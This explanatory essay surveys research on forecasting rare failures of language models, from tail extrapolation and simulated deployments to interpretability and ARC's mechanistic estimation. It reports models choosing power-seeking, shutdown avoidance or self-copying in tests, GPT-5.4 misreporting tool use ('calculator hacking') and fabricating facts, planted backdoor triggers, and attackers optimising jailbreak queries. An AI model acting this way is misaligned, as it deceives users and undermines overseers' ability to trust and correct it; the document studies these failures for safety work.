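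The argument for the straight line is partly an analogy. A model's average prediction error falls as a power law when developers train it with more computation, and searching more queries for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation. The limit theorem also gives some support, since the maxima of many distributions approach the Gumbel form. Neither argument guarantees that ten scores from a small test already lie on the final line.

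Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the ten highest elicitation probabilities lie on such a line. The tenth highest, for a one-in-100 query, is one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the highest, for a one-in-1,000 query, is one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks in size from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and along the line it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in rarity.

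| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

If the developer had asked each of the 1,000 queries once, the chance of seeing any failure would have been about 1 in 6,000. For 100,000 queries, the fitted line gives a chance of about 10%. This is higher than the roughly 1.7% found by multiplying the test figure by a hundred, because the larger set also contains riskier queries than any in the test.

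The forecast is sensitive to the slope. If the highest of the ten probabilities had been one in 1,000, with the others again on a line down to one in a million, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries would be 18% instead of 1.7%. If the highest had been one in 100,000, the forecast would be 0.03%.

The calculation assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, that the line continues smoothly beyond the test data, that no riskier kind of query is missing from the test, and that nobody is searching for queries that cause the failure.

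### How accurate the forecasts were

Anthropic's main test concerned dangerous information about ten chemicals and nine biological subjects. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 queries intended to draw the information out of four Claude models. The researchers made forecasts from at most 1,000 queries and compared them with the results from up to 90,000 others. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, a figure the network can calculate in a single pass.

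The baseline for comparison fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which makes −ln p log-normal. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude:

| Forecast quantity | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the new queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure if each query is asked once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

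(For the second row, the researchers used the probability of a key word instead of the whole sentence.)

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. With 1,000 test queries instead of 100, the average error fell from 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude. The baseline hardly improved, because it depends mostly on ordinary queries, and more of those add little information about the tail. The baseline was also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

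In a smaller experiment, closer to what a developer wants to know, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the key word. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for reusing the highest value in the test, but the experiment went no further than 10,000 queries.

The team also studied ordinary use, with 100,000 instructions that set a model up as an assistant in business, medicine and other fields. Under each instruction, the model answered two-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Anthropic reports that its forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Forecasts are most useful when no instruction in the test has pushed that probability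 above one half. In those cases, the errors rose to 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline, and the gap between them narrowed.

These forecasts reached up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Angell and colleagues also predicted worst-query risk reliably, but for a set of rephrased requests only about 2.3 times as large as their test. Going from 1,000 queries to a day of ChatGPT traffic would mean extrapolating by more than six orders of magnitude. Anthropic expects the line to extend that far, but no one has checked this experimentally. The team also found that its overestimates grew the further it extrapolated.

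### Why the line can be too high or too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the forecast's error into three parts, one of which is the luck of the test. The method assigns the highest of 1,000 scores a rarity of one in 1,001, but that score's average rarity on a logarithmic scale is about one in 1,800. The method places the tenth-highest score almost correctly, so the fitted line is too steep and the forecast tends to be too high.

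An earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, called this the safety-favorable direction. The later version qualifies that description because the size of the bias depends on the number of scores fitted, the length of the forecast and the shape of the tail, so a developer cannot rely on it as a safety margin.

Another part is curvature. The line overshoots if the scores have a lighter tail than an exponential, as bell-curve scores do, and falls short if the tail is heavier.

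The greatest danger is a kind of query that the test happens to lack. Suppose that in the example above, one query in 20,000 belongs to a type that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none of them, in which case the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries would still be 1 in 60. But a deployment of that size would contain about five such queries, and the model would fail on all of them. As with a single big jump in a sum, the ordinary data contain no sign of these failures.

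Schwarzer and Niekum also found that forecasts on real prompts were too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. They used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older ChatGPT models. The score measured how likely a reply was to begin with an offensive word. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

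### Training a model to be predictable

If common queries carry no information about a rare kind, fitting the line better cannot help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test and a large simulated deployment, forecast the deployment from the test, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast error.

A model can also become more predictable by failing more consistently. In a trial without a safeguard, the squared error on new queries fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks the part of each adjustment that would raise a query's risk score.

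In the first experiment, a small language model played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately persuasive, but 0.32% were attacks optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold, which means the error itself fell nearly eightfold. Training the model simply to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards, cut the squared error less than sixfold.

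In the second experiment, a program learned to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding traps, which appeared in about 0.15% of the layouts. The method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. Adding a correction to the forecast raised these factors to 52 for the method and 26 for ordinary training.

Safety training can lower a risk score without making the model safer. The password score covered only the first word of the reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. 388 contained the password before training, and none did afterwards.

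To use the method, the developer needs a deployment-sized training set that already contains the rare kind of query, which limits its use against unknown failures. All the new passwords and layouts were of the same kinds as those in training, so the experiments do not show that training makes a new kind of failure predictable.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

The forecasts so far extend from tested queries to untested ones. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, keep the query fixed and extrapolate from one model to another. They used Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, and a copy from which someone had removed the internal direction that makes it refuse requests. Before each new token, they blended the two models' logits, the scores that a network converts into token probabilities:

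α × (original model) + (1 − α) × (altered model)

This blend is a form of tilting. The model complies often at α = 0 and is the original model at α = 1. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the compliance rate was roughly linear in α wherever the rate was below one half. For example, if the rate is 30% at α = 0.4 and 3% at α = 0.6, extrapolating the line gives an estimate of 3 in 10,000 at α = 1, without sampling the original model. The mathematics of tilting doesn't guarantee a straight line, and they warn that the pattern may not hold in other settings.

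They tested the method on harmful requests that the original model had refused a hundred times in a row. The method had to identify which of these requests that model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. It did this as well as direct sampling, using up to 30 times fewer answers.

This result shows that the method ranks requests well, which is easier than estimating each probability accurately. The method also beat importance sampling, but the importance sampling in that comparison used samples straight from the altered model, without the tuning and blending that Angell and colleagues used. Like importance sampling, the line does not reveal a failure that occurs in the original model but not in the altered one.

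### Forecasts and observed rates

The larger sets in these studies came from the same collections of prompts as the tests. Checking a forecast against a released product's behaviour is harder, because outsiders rarely see the traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and used an automatic judge to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They then counted the same behaviours in real GPT-5.4 conversations. They improved the simulation after the model's release in March 2026, but finalised the forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

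| Behaviour | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Observed per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127 | 322 |
| Lying about tools | 198 | 207 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Awareness of being evaluated | 2.7 | 2.2 |

"Calculator hacking" means that the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error among the 20 forecasts. When the team reran the simulation on GPT-5.4's own conversations, most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software, and less from a shift in what users asked.

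Overall, the simulation worked about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It did better in 8 of the 11 cases where a behaviour's rate changed by at least half.

These forecasts come from direct counting, so they do not test extrapolation into the tail. The lowest observed rate in the table is about one in 45,000, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation would probably miss much rarer failures. The results still show how large the errors can be even without extrapolation.

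Outsiders can use public conversations instead, but they lose some accuracy. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used five OpenAI models to regenerate replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. About 95% of the resulting rates were within a factor of 11 of those in real use. For six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and contains little of the work that people now give to AI agents.

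### Changing traffic and deliberate attacks

Even a small change in users' queries can have a large effect on the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two query distributions can be almost identical by standard measures, yet in a large enough deployment their worst queries can differ by any amount. When they drew the password game's tests only from the mildest family of prompts and the deployments from the others, the squared forecast error for the untrained model rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

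A new model can also fail in ways its predecessors did not, as GPT-5.1 did with calculator hacking. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only once a model meets the full range of real use, and proposes detecting them from users' responses. Anthropic suggests updating forecasts during deployment for a similar reason. OpenAI already does some of the necessary monitoring by checking all tool-using activity in its public deployment of GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour. But a monitor that only flags bad outputs does not measure how close the other queries came to causing one.

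Updating does not solve the problem of attackers. In Anthropic's experiments, the model that wrote the queries received no feedback on which ones had come closest to working. A real attacker can repeatedly modify the best attempt and may soon reach a query that random users would never send. The forecast describes randomly drawn queries, so it puts no limit on what such a search can find.

Testers can also search for failures themselves, and forecasts can help them decide where to spend computation. When Anthropic's researchers chose between many queries from a cheap model and fewer from a better one, the forecast picked the more productive option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the same choice. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. But a search may find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use,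 and testers who find nothing may simply have looked in the wrong place.

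## What explanations of a network say about its rare outputs

Testers would not have to search blindly for failures if they understood how a network computes its outputs. Interpretability researchers try to provide that understanding through explanations, which are simplified accounts of a network, such as a list of the features it represents or a circuit (the small subset of its parts that performs a task). Like the coarse descriptions of an epidemic or a gas, an explanation keeps some quantities and drops the rest. Researchers usually accept an explanation if it is good on average, but it may still be wrong about rare events.

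### How researchers score explanations

For each token, a language model's loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. To score an explanation, researchers replace part of the network with the simplified version, run the result on ordinary text and measure how much the average loss rises. A common score is

loss recovered = (L_deleted − L_explanation) / (L_deleted − L_network)

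Here L_network is the average loss of the intact network, L_deleted is the loss with that part removed, and L_explanation is the loss with the simplified version in its place. If these are 3.0, 8.0 and 3.1, the explanation recovers 98%.

Now suppose the network does something disastrous on one input in a million, and leaving this out of the explanation adds 10 units of loss each time. The average loss rises by 10⁻⁶ × 10 = 10⁻⁵, and the score drops from 98% to 97.9998%. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 3, estimating the average to within half of that change takes about 360 billion tokens. Comparing the two versions on the same tokens takes far fewer, but the sample still has to contain the failure.

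Researchers who score explanations by average loss also have a reason to leave out rare behaviour. Suppose an explanation has room for one more feature, and there are two candidates. The first is active on one token in a thousand and lowers the loss there by 0.1, which improves the average by 10⁻⁴. The second is active on one token in a million and lowers the loss there by 10, which improves the average by 10⁻⁵. Any method that minimises average loss will choose the more common feature.

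A score such as (1/θ) ln E[exp(θ × error)] weights large errors more heavily, using the exponential weighting from Cramér's theorem. With θ = 2, omitting the failure above would raise this score by about 3 instead of 10⁻⁵. But the score would not rise on a sample that lacks the failure, so it helps only if one can also find or calculate the rare errors.

### Listing every feature

Some researchers hoped to make models safe by listing all of their features, an idea that Anthropic's interpretability team called "enumerative safety". If the list were complete and contained nothing resembling an intention to deceive, a developer could rule out deception that no test had triggered, which they could never do by sampling.

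The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to approximate the first network's activations as sums of a few entries from a long dictionary. Its training rewards low average error. A feature that is active on one token in 10 billion has a 45% chance of never appearing in 8 billion tokens of training text. If it does appear once or twice, leaving it out of the dictionary barely raises the average error. The safety argument needs a complete list of features, and a low average error doesn't show that the list is complete.

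Even a complete list of features would not cover their combinations. A million harmless features can form about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples, any of which might do something that none of its members does alone. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer argues similarly that no single neuron can be deceptive, so inspecting neurons one at a time would not reveal that a model is deceptive. He wants to decompose a model into simple pieces and rule out many of them deviating slightly in the same direction, so he proposes requiring the pieces to be independent of one another.

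Some interpretability researchers have since lowered their aims. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering toward problems where it could measure progress directly.

### Testing circuits on their worst inputs

GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, can finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, Mary. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this ability to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. On average, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's preference for the correct name.

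In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso tested this circuit and two others from the literature on individual inputs rather than on average. They replaced the activations outside each circuit with activations from other inputs. For each input, they measured the relative entropy between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's, then examined the inputs with the largest differences. Two of the three circuits, including the one for names, behaved quite differently from the full model on some of these inputs. The inputs were ordinary examples of the task each circuit was supposed to explain, so the failures did not depend on an attacker.

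Ranking inputs this way takes little compute and should probably be routine, but it only finds the worst input in a sample, and inputs outside the sample may be worse.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proved bound covers every input, including those nobody has tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues used explanations of small transformers that pick the largest number in a short list to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. Running the network on every list would also prove such a bound, but there are 16.8 million possible lists of just four whole numbers from 0 to 63. An explanation of how the network finds the largest number lets a proof cover many lists at once.

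"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tests 102 computer-assisted proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds on its accuracy. The tightness of a bound is therefore a fairly good measure of an explanation, and rare inputs can affect it.

These bounds are still far too loose to certify that failures are rare. A proof of 99% accuracy on the 16.8 million lists would allow about 168,000 wrong answers, whereas a failure rate of one in a million would mean about 17.

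The main obstacle was the part of the weights that looks like noise. Random noise mostly cancels, but a proof has to allow for all of it pushing in the same direction, as the small changes in an adversarial input do. The gap between this worst case and the typical one compounds from layer to layer, so the proved bound is likely to be worthless for a large network.

Presuming that the noise cancels can give a much sharper number, but that number is an estimate with no guarantee. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, has chosen this approach.

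### Three one-in-a-million conditions

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the aim with a program that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Suppose that it labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. Suppose also that an analysis of the model and its inputs shows the conditions to be independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one, but about three million are enough to get a rough idea of the three separate probabilities. (For ten per cent accuracy in the product, it would be closer to 300 million.)

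ARC does not expect real networks to have structure this simple, or structure that people could understand. The explanation might be as large as the network and just as hard for people to read. An algorithm would take it as input and calculate the probability.

How good would the algorithm have to be? ARC's answer is its matching sampling principle, a conjecture. Averaging a network's output M over 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² Var(M). The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator that, given the weights and an explanation not much longer than the weights, achieves

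(estimate − E[M])² ≤ ε² Var(M)

in about the same computing time, and does so mechanistically.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a simple analysis suggests that a network with n-bit inputs outputs 0 on average, but 100 test inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because the tests cover only 100 inputs and the rule doesn't allow extending the result to the others. If the network really does always output 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator should not give 1 until that explanation is found.

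The conjecture in this form has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, using the same explanation for all of them. A more practical version adds that a second algorithm can build the explanation while the network trains, using about as much compute as the training itself, which would roughly double the total compute developers need.

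ARC believes this because it thinks a surprising average must have a cause. Suppose a simple argument predicts that a program with 100 input bits outputs 1 half of the time, but the true rate is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because parts of the program reuse the same inputs, an explanation can describe the reuse. If only ten of the bits matter and the 49% is an accident, the estimator can check all 1,024 cases. This is a plausibility argument, and the best evidence comes from cases that ARC has solved.

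### Cumulant propagation, step by step

The most developed case is in Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) are the fully connected networks of the earlier theorems. Those theorems averaged over random draws of the weights, whereas Wu and colleagues take the weights of one particular network and estimate its average output over random inputs.

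Their method follows the cumulants of the activations from layer to layer. Cumulants are the coefficients in the expansion of the function λ from Cramér's theorem:

λ(θ) = κ₁θ + κ₂θ²/2 + κ₃θ³/6 + …

The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third and higher cumulants are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. A group of neurons also has joint cumulants, the simplest of which is covariance.

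1. Start with the inputs. They are independent and follow the standard bell curve, so every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
2. Multiply by the weights. Each neuron receives a weighted sum, and the cumulants of weighted sums follow exactly from those of the terms. A covariance uses the weight matrix twice and a third-order cumulant uses it three times.
3. Apply the activation function. No simple exact rule exists here, so the algorithm expands the function in Hermite polynomials, a family suited to bell curves, and drops the higher terms.
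4. Repeat for every layer, keeping cumulants up to some order K. The mean at the last layer is the estimate.

No input ever passes through the network.

Step 3 hides a difficulty. If two neurons receive bell-curve inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance c, the covariance of their ReLU outputs is

c/4 + c²/(4π) + smaller terms

At width 256, two different neurons typically have a c of about 1/16, so keeping only the first term gives an error of about 2%, and less in wider networks. For a neuron paired with itself, c is 1. The first term gives a variance of 0.25, but the true value is 0.34, and widening the network does not reduce this error. Wu and colleagues therefore treat repeated neurons separately, by expanding powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. For odd K, they also track one extra number that summarises the next order. Without these two refinements,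 the error stopped shrinking as the width grew.

With them, the mean squared error falls as 1/nᴷ for width n and fixed depth. The best version of the method provably needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same small error. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used ReLU.

### How well it estimates rare events

The test for rare events used networks with four hidden layers of width 256 and a threshold in place of the last ReLU. The task was then to estimate the probability that a neuron's input exceeds 3. With K = 3, the calculation took about as much computation as running 5,695 samples.

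If an event's true probability is about one in 570,000, a hundredth of 1/5,695, then 5,695 samples have a 1% chance of producing it even once. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% at that probability. Direct sampling would need about 6.3 million samples to match that error, over a thousand times as many. Cumulant propagation outperformed every baseline until the probabilities fell to around one in 50 million, nearly 10,000 times below 1/5,695.

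Using three cumulants improves on the bell curve, but the approximation should still lose accuracy further from the mean. A few cumulants determine λ(θ) near θ = 0, while the rate function far from the mean depends on λ at larger θ, where the omitted terms matter more.

### Random, shallow and Gaussian

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows as (depth/width)ᴷ, so at K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply it by eight. Their experiments fit this pattern, as does a public contest that ARC announced in June 2026. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes the contest's two main phases, and 504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes a third-order cumulant entry to Phase 2.

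| Test | Width | Layers | Width ÷ depth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 256 | 2 | 128 | about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling |
| Wu and colleagues | 256 | 4 | 64 | 10 to 100 times as efficient |
| Wu and colleagues | 256 | 8 | 32 | worse than sampling at K = 4 |
| Contest, Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 8 | best entries tended to be variations of sampling |
| Contest, Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 504aldo's entry stood around tenth before the close |

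The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance. The Phase 1 result counts against the idea that mechanistic methods should match sampling everywhere, but it shows only that nobody has found a good mechanistic method for deep networks yet.

Training is a bigger problem than depth. The method works because random weights keep the activations close to a bell curve, so the low-order cumulants capture most of what matters. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), training can make particular high-order deviations much more important, and the algorithm would then need advice about which ones to track. The paper compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which would update the advice after each training step, does not exist yet.

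The inputs in these tests also follow a bell curve, unlike prompts. The method produces an estimate whose accuracy is proved only on average over random weights. A developer who applied it to one network would get no warning if its estimate for that network were inaccurate.

### An earlier loss to importance sampling

Wu and Hilton have already tested related ideas on trained language models. Their method that recombined activations, which grew out of ARC's thinking, did worse than importance sampling. In a talk called *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton noted that methods using a network's internals still beat naive sampling. ARC then turned to random networks, where it could make and check precise claims.

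David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, regards the experiment as a negative result for the programme and has published the most detailed criticism of it.

### Matolcsi's objections

One objection is that the frequency of a rare output also depends on the inputs. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in 1 of 125 billion prompts, but if a tenth of the prompts with one property also have the other two, they occur together in 1 of 50,000. This correlation depends on the people who write the prompts, so analyzing the weights can't be relied on to reveal it.

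In reply, Winer distinguishes the model from the data. Training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, so nobody should trust the model's behaviour on a sample. The inputs have not been optimised to fool anyone, so ARC is content to learn about them by sampling. This argument is reasonable for most human prompts, but less convincing for agents that read text written by other AI models. Rare correlations also remain just as hard to observe.

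Matolcsi also doubts that everything in a network has an explanation. That "Obama" follows "Barack", for example, is just a brute fact. If an explanation can include such facts without accounting for them, it might also include "the model behaves well when asked to", which could conceal deception. ARC's researchers agree that no realistic application can avoid this problem. They now hold that only the data contains brute facts, and that everything a network computes from them has an explanation. This position is clearer and bolder than the one Matolcsi was criticising. Wu and colleagues accept that it would mean estimating how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

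Matolcsi's broadest complaint is that estimating the probability of rare outputs looks impossible. One example is the chance that a chatbot given ten random words will write at least a hundred words that end in a death threat. A story can reach that ending in countless ways, and Matolcsi does not see how anyone could add them up. ARC usually answered that its estimates need only be as good as what the model itself "knows", but after more than a year there, Matolcsi still could not say exactly what that meant.

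### Triggers that nobody can find

Cryptography sets a limit on all these methods. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two unknown primes. A model could behave perfectly until a prompt contains those primes. Checking them takes one multiplication, but no known method can find them on today's computers. The probability that a random prompt contains them is so close to zero that a correct estimate would look like proof of safety. Training the model to lower that estimate would hardly change anything.

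In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant a trigger that lets them change its output on any input, and that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input that activates the trigger. For some kinds of network, even a person who can read all the weights cannot tell that the trigger is there.

Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Winer concedes that if someone did this to a network's weights, standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC plans to watch training and record structure as it forms, before anything can hide it, but that would not help a company that downloads a finished model.

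These results rule out a general method for certifying that arbitrary weights have no rare failures. They concern deliberately designed triggers and do not show that ordinary training produces any.

### The state of the programme in December 2026

Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, returned as its director in 2026 and describes its plan as two bets in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026). He thinks it is very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the programme fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

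*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reported on a stronger version of the matching sampling principle. Sampling with N inputs has a squared error proportional to 1/N, so the sum of its squared errors over all N grows without limit. Hilton and colleagues had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has squared errors with a finite sum, which would make it slightly better than sampling. They found such estimators for several problems, including estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. An internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to a central form of the conjecture, which ARC checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The main conjecture is very likely false as well.

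The result does not refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues call it only a small negative update on the principle. The practical loss is larger, because "mechanistic" still has no formal definition, and strictly beating sampling would have been a substitute criterion that AI systems could search for and verify. That criterion was also imperfect, since methods that spread their samples evenly often meet it without being mechanistic.

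The conjecture took about a person-year of work. Hilton and colleagues now consider that effort a strategic mistake, because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of settling such a formal problem. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, so that it can use more capable systems when they arrive.
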